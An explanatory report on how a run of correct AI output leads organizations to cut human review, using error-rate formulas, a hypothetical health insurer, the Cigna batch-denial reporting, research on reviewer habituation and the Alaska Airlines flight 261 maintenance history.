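# How a Record of Correct AI Output Loosens Human Review

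## What human review of AI output consists of

In human review of AI output, a person examines something an AI system has produced, or an action it proposes, before the output or action takes effect or soon after. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in working use across 26 fields, 74% of which relied mainly on people to judge the results. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and deal with anomalies. When a system is repeatedly right, the people who check it tend to look at fewer cases, spend less time on each one and stop asking a colleague to look as well.

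At a hypothetical health insurer, an AI system reads each incoming claim and drafts a decision to pay or refuse it. Of the 10,000 decisions it drafts each month, 50 (0.5%) are wrong, such as refusing a blood test that the policy covers or paying for a treatment that it excludes. Claims staff read the drafts and release them. Nobody at the insurer knows the error rate; they know only about the mistakes the staff find. This example is similar to practice at real insurers. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reports a 2024–25 survey by the US association of state insurance regulators, in which 84% of health insurers used AI for processes such as fraud detection and prior authorization (the insurer's advance approval of a treatment).

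### What an organization can cut

Reviewing AI output takes more than clicking "approve". In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its findings on automated recruitment tools, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, counts a person as involved only if they consider whether the system's output is appropriate and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarizing the regulator's draft guidance, adds that the person must look at the output while the decision can still change and must understand the system's limitations. This report also counts checks made after a decision takes effect if it can still be reversed, such as an insurer's audit of yesterday's payments.

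Review in this sense has four parts that an organization can reduce separately. One is the share of cases that people examine. A shop that checks one self-scanned basket in twenty examines 5%. The right share is hard to guess from accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. In recruitment, the share can be zero for some applicants. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals in which 37% had fully automated rejections.

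Reviewers can spend less time on each case while still reviewing every one. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the US insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software selected the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna (2023) disputes the account. It says the process uses simple software, not AI, to match billing codes, and that no patient is denied care because the process runs after treatment. The case shows how little review a signature can involve, but it is not evidence about AI.

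A third way to reduce review is to use fewer separate checks. A software team may require two colleagues to approve every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) and later require only one. The team loses less if the checks tend to catch the same defects. Boehm and Basili, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), concluded from their studies that peer reviews, analysis tools and testing catch different classes of defects. A second check adds most when it is independent, meaning that its mistakes are not correlated with those of the thing it checks.

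The last part of human review is the set of conditions that trigger a check. If a bank calls customers only about payments above a set amount, raising that amount reduces the number of calls without changing how carefully staff make them. In health insurance, an AI system may decide which cases get checked. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter says that software approves requests that look simple and low-risk and sends the rest to a clinician. Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she has an interest in the matter. She says physicians used to review random samples of the approved requests but now examine the cases the software sends them. They therefore don't see the requests that the software wrongly approves.

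These parts trade off against one another because reviewers' hours are limited. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that AI-written submissions threaten to overwhelm, Naito (2026) writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where the number of outputs (V) times the reviewer time each needs at the required depth (L) cannot exceed the time available (C). Four minutes is a realistic L. Cigna's dashboards listed that target for a prior authorization in early 2022, according to a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group, and medical directors objected that they could not do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, the imaginary insurer's 10,000 drafts take about 670 hours, roughly the working month of four people. At 1.2 seconds each, they would take three hours and twenty minutes. If the number of drafts doubles and the insurer hires nobody, the same four people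 will read half the drafts, give each one two minutes, or do something in between, whether or not anybody chooses which.

### Counting the errors that review finds and misses

Three rates are enough to describe the insurer's month. The true error rate, e, is the fraction of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The share reviewed, s, is the fraction of outputs that a person examines at all. The catch rate, c, is the probability that a reviewer who examines a wrong output notices that it is wrong. When a reviewer finds a wrong draft and somebody logs it, it becomes a recorded error. A wrong draft that passes review, or that nobody reviews, and then takes effect is an escaped error. For N outputs:

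recorded errors = N·e·s·c

escaped errors = N·e·(1 − s·c)

Of N outputs with error rate e, N·e are wrong. Reviewers see a fraction s of the wrong outputs and notice a fraction c of those they see, and the rest go uncaught. Suppose the insurer's staff examine every draft (s = 1) and notice 60% of the wrong ones (c = 0.6). Of 10,000 drafts a month, 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 are wrong. The staff find 50 × 0.6 = 30 of them, and the other 20 go out as wrong decisions.

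The 60% comes from software, where Boehm and Basili reported that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%. Those reviewers were reading other people's code, with time set aside for it, so the number is only a reasonable placeholder for claims staff. Naito uses nearly the same two formulas, with one detection probability d in place of s·c, and points out their most important consequence, which is that institutions observe and respond to only the errors that review detects. The insurer's monthly report will show 30 mistakes in 10,000, or 0.3%, and somebody will probably read that as the AI's error rate.

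The formulas are simpler than any real claims office in several ways.

- They assume that the reviewed cases are a random sample. If a flagging system chooses them, s has to mean the share of *wrong* outputs that reach a reviewer, which may be far higher or far lower than the share of all outputs.
- They assume that reviewers log what they catch. A clerk who quietly corrects a draft and moves on has prevented an escape and left no record of it.
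- They leave out the harm that reviewers do when they change a correct draft into a wrong one.

The catch rate is also an average over very different mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI-drafted legal documents, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An invented citation is an error of commission, which a reader can find by looking it up. Leaving out a controlling precedent is an error of omission, which a reader can find only by doing the research again. The insurer's drafts contain both kinds. A reviewer who opens the policy can see that a draft quotes the wrong clause, but nothing in a draft shows that it overlooked a doctor's letter in the claimant's file. An overall c of 60% could combine a rate of 90% for errors of commission with 10% for errors of omission.

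Claimants' appeals can expose some mistakes that review missed. But according to ProPublica, a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a refusal made through its batch process. People who were wrongly refused may well appeal more often than that, but hardly anyone reports a claim that the insurer paid by mistake.

### How review comes to loosen

Sometimes somebody reduces review deliberately. Executives at Cigna, for example, designed its batch process, and a former official told ProPublica that the legal department had looked at the idea and approved it. The motives were financial. Processing a refusal the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, a presentation included an estimate that the company would refuse more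 than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review, and save about $2.4 million. So besides removing existing scrutiny, the change produced new refusals that doctors signed with very little review. Here, "planned reduction" means only a cut that somebody makes on stated evidence and with a condition for reversing it, so a deliberate decision like Cigna's does not automatically qualify. Whether the evidence is good enough is a separate question with its own tests.

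Managers can also tolerate loosening that they never ordered. Staff work around the written rule, and the people in charge let them because the queue clears every day and harm seldom follows. One of the ICO's case studies comes close to this. A hiring manager trained to review every candidate's score concentrates on the candidates the software marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, despite the training. Employers generally told the ICO that they required managers to look at the scores, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on them when applications piled up. It is hard to say how many of those employers knew what was happening and tolerated it, and how many were unaware of it.

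Sometimes review becomes less thorough without anyone noticing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from a concept that came out of research on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because people repeat it without disaster. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. At the insurer, the average time per draft might fall from four minutes to ninety seconds over a year while every monthly report truthfully states that staff reviewed 100% of drafts. Asking the staff would not help much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software), in which participants felt confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks unsuited to revealing the fault.

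A decision to loosen review leaves a document that someone can revisit, and a supervisor who tolerates shortcuts at least knows about them and could stop them. When review loosens unnoticed, the insurer keeps planning as if c were 60%.

### Changes in the AI and in the reviewers

Loosened review is easy to confuse with the AI getting worse, because both let more mistakes through. The formulas separate the two effects. The table shows the insurer's month with s = 1 throughout.

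| What changes | e | c | Recorded errors | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| The AI gets worse | 1% | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Review loosens | 0.5% | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| The AI gets better | 0.25% | 60% | 15 | 10 |

If the AI deteriorates and review holds steady, recorded and escaped errors both rise, and the insurer has a fair chance of noticing. If review loosens, recorded errors fall as escaped errors rise. The bottom two rows are hard to distinguish because an insurer that sees recorded errors fall from 30 to 15 cannot tell from that number whether the AI is making half as many mistakes or the staff are catching half as many.

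Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but acknowledge that they did not measure the agents' code quality directly and that all four agents they analysed individually received updates during the period. Their caution seems right, because reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code had improved.

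Loosening happens to reviewers who can do the work. A person who could not recognize a wrong claim decision on their first day has a low catch rate from the start, and the remedy is to train or replace them. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. They probably do this because they have less time, since it would be odd if promotion had made them less able. Lack of time is only one cause, though. Automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, can occur even when reviewers have plenty of time.

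This raises two questions for the insurer and others in its position. The first is why a run of correct drafts leads capable staff and sensible managers to check less when 50 drafts a month are still wrong. The second is when they should check less. A system that really has improved does need less checking, and at some error rate, paying someone to read every draft costs more than the mistakes they would prevent.

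## How a good record leads to less checking

When the insurer's staff check all 10,000 drafts in a month, they spend about 670 hours and catch 30 mistakes that would have led to wrong decisions. The manager sees those hours in the payroll and in the queue of waiting claims, but has to imagine the benefit, because nobody appeals or complains about a decision that never went out.

Dividing the hours by the mistakes found gives 22 hours per mistake, which already sounds expensive. If the staff become less attentive and find only 15 mistakes in the same hours, the figure rises to 44 hours, so poor reviewing makes review look like a waste of money. If the manager then asks the staff to read fewer drafts, they record fewer errors and the next monthly report looks better, which gives the manager more reason to trust the AI and cut review again.

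Suppose the AI makes 50 mistakes every month, and the manager decides that 30 recorded errors a month justify reading every draft. The manager then sets the share of drafts to read each month in proportion to the previous month's recorded errors. As long as the staff notice 60% of wrong drafts, they find 30 errors and go on reading everything. If the catch rate slips to 54% and stays there, perhaps because attention fades when almost every draft is correct, they find 27 errors and read 90% of the drafts the next month. They find about 24 errors in those, so the month after that they read 81%. After twelve such adjustments they read 28% of the drafts, find seven or eight errors a month and let 42 through, up from 20 at the start.

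Real managers are less mechanical than this rule, and a scandal over one wrong refusal might lead them to restore full review overnight. But like many real decisions, the rule does not use the true error rate.

### How less review improves the figures

Careful managers would want to know the error rate among the drafts that staff read, as well as the error count. The rate corrects one distortion but not another. In the table, the AI makes its usual 50 mistakes in 10,000 drafts, and staff choose at random which drafts to read.

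| Review | Drafts read | Recorded errors | Errors per draft read | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft, 60% of errors noticed | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 20 |
| A random 20%, 60% noticed | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 44 |
| A random 20%, 30% noticed | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% | 47 |
| No drafts | 0 | 0 | none | 50 |

Reading a fifth of the drafts cuts the number of errors found from 30 to 6, while the rate per draft read stays at 0.3%. Anyone who looks at the rate will see that the AI has not changed, but may overlook that the number of wrong decisions reaching claimants has more than doubled.

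When the staff also hurry, the recorded error rate halves. Three errors in 2,000 drafts is 0.15%, and a manager who calculated the rate correctly would conclude that the AI now makes half as many mistakes. With an average of six recorded errors a month, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about one month in seven, so a month with few errors by chance can look the same as a month of careless review.

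A team that stops checking altogether has a perfect record, because all 50 mistakes go out and none is logged. A reader can discount that record if the report says that nobody read the drafts. A team that opens every draft and approves it unread is harder to detect, because it can truthfully report finding no errors in 10,000 reviewed drafts. A careful team whose AI never made a mistake would report the same figures.

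Even a diligent team's record can overstate the AI's accuracy if the team and the AI find the same cases difficult. Ghanem (2026) models this for software in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The probability that a flaw gets past a checker is the builder's average rate of making flaws times the checker's average rate of missing them, plus the covariance of the two rates. The covariance is positive when both do worse on the same cases.

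Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's 10,000 drafts concern complicated claims and contain 40 of the 50 mistakes. Reviewers miss 80% of errors in complicated claims and 30% in simple ones. An auditor who planted known errors at random across all the drafts would find that reviewers miss 40% of the planted errors, and would expect reviewers to miss 20 of the AI's 50 mistakes. They actually miss 35, with 32 in complicated claims and 3 in simple ones, so the staff record 15 errors instead of the 30 the auditor expected.

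Ghanem argues that AI systems with shared training data or a common ancestor should overlap in this way when one checks another. He presents the claim about a full cycle of building, defending and testing software as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly. He also points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, so the problem applies to the insurer's clerks too.

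### Selective labels and verification bias

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines the same kind of missing evidence in data where someone's earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Its main example is bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. Testing a prediction algorithm on released defendants therefore covers only people whom judges already thought safe. Judges also respond to things the file leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so an analyst can't assume that a jailed defendant would have acted the same way as a released one with the same file.

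At the insurer, people learn whether a draft was right or wrong only if a clerk opens it. They can easily count unopened drafts as correct because nobody has found errors in them. Checking a random sample avoids this, but clerks who choose freely will open the drafts that look odd, and people can't learn much about the ordinary-looking drafts from the errors those clerks find.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by comparing judges who release many people with judges who release few, assuming that both see similar defendants. The insurer could make a related comparison by assigning drafts to clerks at random. If one clerk finds errors in 0.4% of drafts over many months and another in 0.1%, the difference comes from the clerks, since the drafts they receive are on average the same.

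The medical version of this problem is called verification bias. Researchers measure how well a scan detects cancer by comparing its results with biopsies, but doctors mostly order biopsies for people whose scans looked suspicious. Many cancers that the scan missed are therefore never counted, and the estimate of its sensitivity (the share of people with cancer it flags) is too high.

The insurer would have this problem if it used software to choose which drafts to check. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drafts as doubtful, and these contain 30 of the 50 mistakes. Staff read only the flagged drafts and notice 18 of the 30. Every recorded error comes from a flagged draft, so the software appears to miss nothing, although 20 mistakes went out in the drafts it didn't flag.

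A small random sample is enough to correct the estimate. If staff also read 5% of the unflagged drafts, or 450 of them, they will on average come across one of the 20 mistakes and have a 60% chance of noticing it. Multiplying that 0.6 by 20 gives an estimate of 12 errors in the unflagged pile. The software therefore flagged 18 of an estimated 30 errors, or 60%. That rate is correct even though staff overlook many errors, because they overlook the same proportion in both piles. If they read the unflagged drafts less carefully because the software didn't flag them, the software will again look better than it is. The physicians Stacie Sutter described no longer sample approved requests, so they can't make this correction.

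### What organizations learn from success

Better statistics would help the insurer's manager, but organizations also cut safeguards after success when their evidence is accurate. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, partly explain the loss of the space shuttle this way. A successful organization suspects it is spending more on safety than it needs to, so it cuts something. When it succeeds again, it takes that as confirmation and cuts a little more. Many of these cuts are sensible because some precautions are excessive, but each success shows only that the last cut did not cause a failure that time. NASA had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The design did not allow for this erosion, but NASA treated the safe return of those flights as a reason to accept it.

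Levinthal and March (1993) add in *The Myopia of Learning* that competence makes this worse. An organization that learns from its mistakes makes fewer of them, so its recent experience is mostly successes, and it overestimates how well it would handle something new. At the insurer, a clerk who joined after the AI had become reliable might go months without seeing a seriously wrong refusal, and would know only from other people that they happen.

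The most direct experimental evidence concerns near misses, in which luck prevents a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure.

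In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, though lowering it could have been reasonable after a hazard had repeatedly done no harm. If the same holds at the insurer, showing managers the correct error rate may not change what they are willing to cut. However, the participants were judging described situations and were not answerable for the results.

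Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw near misses as disasters that did not occur, and were more willing to protect themselves when they saw them as disasters that almost happened. Every recorded error at the insurer can be seen either way. When a clerk stops the AI from wrongly refusing a cancer scan, staff can take this as evidence that review works, or as a sign that a tired clerk could have let the refusal through.

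Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) explains why the cuts tend to go in one direction even when nobody misreads anything. It describes an organization's daily practice as a point moving inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs more than the organization can afford. Beyond the second, it demands more effort than the staff can give, and beyond the third, it is no longer safe. Managers push the point away from the cost boundary, and workers push it away from the workload boundary. Together, these daily pressures move practice towards the safety boundary, which is usually unmarked until somebody crosses it.

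Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. If an insurer has an accurate AI, clerks who check it and an appeals process, one layer can weaken a good deal without any visible effect, because the others still stop most of the harm. Rasmussen's model of accidents is qualitative, so it can't predict how fast a particular organization will drift. Good documentation of drift is also rare, because organizations seldom record each small relaxation and the reasons for it, though airlines have to.

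### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The jackscrew assembly, which tilts the horizontal part of the tail to control the aircraft's pitch, had failed. In this assembly, a long steel screw turns inside a nut of softer metal, and the nut wears. Grease slows the wear. Mechanics track the wear with an end play check, measuring how far the screw can move within the nut. This distance is 0.003 to 0.010 inch in a new assembly, and mechanics must replace the assembly if it exceeds 0.040 inch.

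The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced how often Alaska greased the assembly and how often it measured the wear. The airline set some of these intervals in months, and the NTSB converted those to approximate flight hours.

| From | Lubrication every | Wear measured every |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 hours | 5,000 hours |
| March 1987 | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |
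| July 1988 | 1,000 hours | 6,400 hours |
| February 1991 | 1,200 hours | 6,400 hours |
| December 1994 | 1,600 hours | 6,400 hours |
| 1996 | 2,550 hours | 9,550 hours |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 hours | 2,000 hours |

Alaska Airlines shortened the lubrication interval in 1987, but by 1996 it was more than seven times the 300 to 350 hours in the original design documents.

In 1988 Alaska Airlines abolished the inspection that had included lubrication and moved lubrication to every eighth "A check", a lighter routine inspection. It also began to schedule the wear measurement every 26 months, however much the aircraft flew. Mechanics did not have to write down a reading within the limits, so the airline's required records could not have shown that a nut was wearing too fast. A gap of 0.012 inch and a gap of 0.039 inch could look the same in those records, with no problem reported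 for either.

Alaska did A checks less often from 1991, every 150 hours, and again from 1994, every 200 hours. Jackscrew lubrication was still due at every eighth A check, so the interval between lubrications grew again, to 1,600 hours by 1994. Past A checks could show what happened to a jackscrew greased every 1,000 hours but not every 1,600, because Alaska had not yet run its aircraft that way.

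Evidence existed outside the airline. In 1984 the manufacturer told operators about three assemblies that had worn out in under 6,000 hours, two of which had dry grease passages, and in 1991 it repeated its advice to lubricate every 600 hours. The 1991 letter included a survey showing that MD-80 operators lubricated every 804 hours on average. The NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department had received that letter.

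To support the 1996 extension of the wear check, Alaska reviewed the faults that mechanics had written up during major inspections of five aircraft, out of a fleet of just over 40. The review identified two other lubrication tasks that had produced faults, and Alaska kept those at shorter intervals. But a review of written faults cannot detect a part that wears steadily within its limits, and nobody considered the wear check separately.

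The airline supported the lubrication extension that July by citing new industry guidance that allowed 3,600 hours. The official who chaired the review behind that guidance testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported it. The review had assessed a whole package of tasks together, had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours and had not consulted the manufacturer's design engineers. Alaska was therefore relying on guidance based on airlines' records, which had the same gap. According to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), the board found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had repeatedly allowed the longer intervals without good reason.

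The safety margin was large enough that all this went unnoticed for years. A Boeing manager testified that a nut worn to the 0.040 limit was still ten times stronger than it needed to be. He also said that in over 95 million flight hours nobody had reported a fatigue failure in the tube inside the screw. The tube had an excellent record, but the threads of the nut wore away.

Alaska had one clear chance to notice, in September 1997, when a mechanic and an inspector measured the gap on the accident aircraft at 0.040 inch and planned to replace the nut. The airline did not stock the part, and the aircraft was due back in service within days. Three days later a lead mechanic on another shift crossed out the plan, because 0.040 was within the limit, and ordered a new measurement. It came out at 0.033 five times, the shift's note ended "so far so good," and the aircraft left.

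Even at 0.033 inch, the nut had worn about 50 percent faster than the manufacturer expected, if it started with the 0.007-inch gap that the NTSB assumes for a new part. Mechanics had measured the same aircraft in 1993 and 1995, but they weren't required to keep those readings, so nobody had a trend to look at. The inspector who first proposed the replacement told investigators that a part at the edge of its limit was a worry if nobody would check it again for two years.

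The checks were also weaker than they appeared in the log. The NTSB found the end play measurement unreliable, and in some tests, tools Alaska had made gave readings up to about 0.005 inch lower than the manufacturer's. (Investigators could not test the tool from 1997, and Alaska maintains that the manufacturer made that one.) Boeing estimated that lubrication took 4.5 hours of work, but the mechanic who last did it on this aircraft, in September 1999, thought it took about an hour. Asked how he judged whether he had done it properly, he answered, "I don't." The log listed the job as done. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, investigators found after the crash that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads.

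The aircraft had flown 8,885 hours since mechanics last measured the nut, and the next measurement was due about two months after the crash. On the 1985 schedule, they would have measured it again in early 1999, though they might still have got a wrong reading. The direct cause was too little grease, but the NTSB listed the longer intervals as contributing factors. It concluded that the longer interval between wear checks let the damage progress to failure "without the opportunity for detection".

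After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect every aircraft of this type. According to an NTSB investigator's account in AVM Magazine, two more had severely worn nuts, and both belonged to Alaska Airlines. The FAA also began requiring operators to report their end play measurements to Boeing, including those within limits.

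## Efficiency against thoroughness in reviewing AI-generated work

The lead mechanic who cancelled the replacement of the nut on the Alaska Airlines aircraft in 1997 stayed within the written limit and got the aircraft back into service. If the threads had held, nobody would remember the decision. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel wrote about decisions of this kind in his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*, whose title refers to the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off.

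Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, lecture slides with the same title as the book, defines the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off as one that people and organizations practically always make. They balance the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against the time, effort and materials they spend doing it. They cannot maximize both, and an activity needs some minimum of each to succeed. For the insurer's clerk, opening the claimant's file is preparation and releasing the decision is the activity.

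The balance depends on what other people demand. According to AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, he holds that people cut thoroughness to meet their targets when demands for output are high, and give up efficiency to meet safety goals when demands for safety are high.

Trading thoroughness for efficiency usually works, and a lot of ordinary work would stop without it. Employees can hurt an employer without going on strike by following every rule to the letter. Hollnagel's slides describe air traffic controllers at Frankfurt who shorten the standard phrases they use with arriving aircraft, saving about 1.7 seconds each time. With 50 arrivals an hour and 14 transmissions per arrival, saving even one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes an hour.

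The same habit also produces the accidents. Hollnagel retells a case from 1931 in which a saw operator lost his thumb pushing a board past the blade with his fingers, although his employer had provided a push stick. He had done it that way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without getting hurt. An investigator who looked only at the accident would call the method a violation, even though it had been quick and effective on all the earlier boards. Hollnagel concludes that the trade-off is "never wrong in itself", and that people demand thoroughness once hindsight has shown that efficiency was the wrong choice. That conclusion is easier to accept in the controllers' case than in the saw operator's, because he was risking a thumb to save a few seconds.

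*Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) lists 17 rules of thumb that people use to save time at work, including "It looks fine", "It normally works" and "It will be checked later by someone else". These three are reasonable most of the time, and somebody reviewing AI output can easily start to rely on them.

### Cheap drafts, expensive checks

Before the insurer bought its AI system, a clerk had to open the file to write a decision, so drafting forced some checking. Now the AI system writes the draft, and the clerk has to decide separately, 10,000 times a month, whether to open the file.

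In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines a bank whose AI system prepares loan documents in three minutes and whose staff then spend 11 hours verifying them. Suppose an employee could have prepared the same documents in eight hours. The bank then loses three hours on every loan, and it saves time only if checking takes less than about eight hours. Since drafting already takes almost no time, any saving has to come from the reviewer spending less time checking. Hall thinks commercial pressure tempts companies to advertise the three minutes and leave out the hours of verification.

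Software developers complain about the same shift. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Another reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", whereas reviewers could once assume that the author had at least read it. Baltes and colleagues found the posts by searching for the phrase "ai slop", so their sample can't show how common these complaints are among developers.

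Hollnagel's book describes what people do when they have more information than time. They skip some of it, take it in less precisely, put it off until things are quieter, or ignore whole categories. A clerk with twice as many drafts to review might release some unread, skim the rest, leave the long ones for Friday, or read only refusals. Reading only refusals makes the most sense if wrong refusals do the most harm, but then nobody finds the claims the insurer pays by mistake.

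### Polish, passing tests and explanations

Checking only the decisions that look careless is a less effective shortcut than it used to be. Suppose trainees write the insurer's 10,000 decisions and get 50 wrong, and 30 of those 50 also look careless, with a missing date or an unfinished sentence. A clerk who opens the file only when a decision looks careless can find up to 30 of the mistakes. If the AI also gets 50 wrong but writes them as neatly as the other 9,950, the same clerk finds almost none, despite being just as diligent as before.

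Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, fit this effect into a wider theory. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, kept those from 2025 and 2026 that discussed code review, and randomly sampled 3,100 of them. A language model then labelled passages from a neutral viewpoint, one alert to ways AI might harm review and one alert to ways it might help. It had to support every label with a verbatim quotation. From about 4,800 labels the researchers built, mostly by hand, a causal diagram with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

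In that diagram, polished code and larger workloads both make review shallower, and shallower review catches fewer defects. Polished code also gets through review faster, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to reviewers paying less attention. Sceptical reviewers work more slowly but find more defects. One developer, for example, reads AI code as if it came from a junior colleague who is "super confident, but only moderately competent".

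This is evidence about what practitioners believe. Early adopters and companies selling review tools write many of these articles, and some of the posts may be AI-generated. Agarwal and colleagues call the result a proposed theory to be tested and acknowledge that another team could have drawn the diagram differently.

Developers who know that polish is misleading might compensate for it, and many say they do. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 64.9% had less initial trust in AI code. The table shows what respondents said most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it, and what they do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time.

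| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced by reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Convinced by tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Convinced by an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| If unsure, approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If unsure, block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The change for explanations could be chance once the researchers correct for testing several answers at once. The others are too large for that.

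For AI-written code, more respondents said they would run or inspect the tests (65.0% against 52.1%), but fewer would accept tests as a sufficient reason to approve. Both answers make sense if the AI also wrote the tests. A mistake about what the code should do may then be in both the code and the tests, so the tests pass. The AI's explanation can also be clear and still rest on that mistake.

I would not take the survey as a description of what reviewers do, because ticking "block" on a questionnaire has no consequences, whereas blocking a real pull request annoys a colleague and leaves the change in the queue. Yu and colleagues, who tracked actual reviews, found that approval of AI-written changes rose as reviewers gained experience. Rahman and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label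 had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer can sincerely hold AI code to a higher standard and still not apply it late in the day with 30 changes waiting.

### Counting on somebody else's check

Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), another review of Hollnagel's book, retells a near-accident on a vintage sightseeing aircraft. Its fuel gauges were inaccurate, so the crew measured the fuel by dipping the tanks before flights. One day the trip fuel was in the auxiliary tanks and only the reserve was in the main tanks, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The pilot asked whether somebody had dipped the main tanks and was truthfully told yes. The engines failed shortly into the flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. At the insurer, a truthful yes to "has a person reviewed this?" can likewise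 leave out what the person asking needs to know.

Longer chains of review are worse because each person's shortcut depends on somebody else not taking one. Hounsgaard describes a Danish family doctor who reads only the headings of CT scan reports, which normally works and leaves more time for other patients. Hospital staff put the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading and leave incidental findings in the text. Physicians at the spine centre, who have to assess every referral on the day it arrives, usually don't look at the scan because the hospital and the family doctor have already checked it. An incidental finding that needs treatment could pass all three without being treated.

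This sort of reliance can make two reviewers less effective than one. Suppose two clerks at the insurer read every draft, and each independently notices 60% of the wrong ones. Of 50 wrong drafts, 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 get past both clerks. If each clerk relaxes because of the other and notices only 30%, then 50 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5 get through, more than the 20 that one careful clerk would miss alone. Adding the second clerk lets more mistakes through whenever it pushes both catch rates below about 37%.

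Clinicians who use AI to draft replies to patients face all of these temptations at once. For example, a patient might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and the AI might draft a kind, well-organized reply that is right for most people but ignores the blood thinner on her medication list. Nothing in the text looks wrong, and the clinician might assume that the software has read the patient's record or that the pharmacist will notice the problem.

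Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, suggests occasionally putting errors into AI outputs and tracking whether reviewers find them. Counting the drafts that clinicians send unedited would not measure how carefully they review, because careful readers also send good drafts unchanged. Planting errors in patient messages would have to happen in a simulation, or with a reliable way to stop any error that a clinician missed.

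### Thoroughness now for efficiency later

Hollnagel also writes in his slides, "Efficiency in the future requires thoroughness in the present." He is discussing accident investigation, where investigators can save time by sorting events into known causes but then learn less from them. The point also applies to reviewing AI-generated work.

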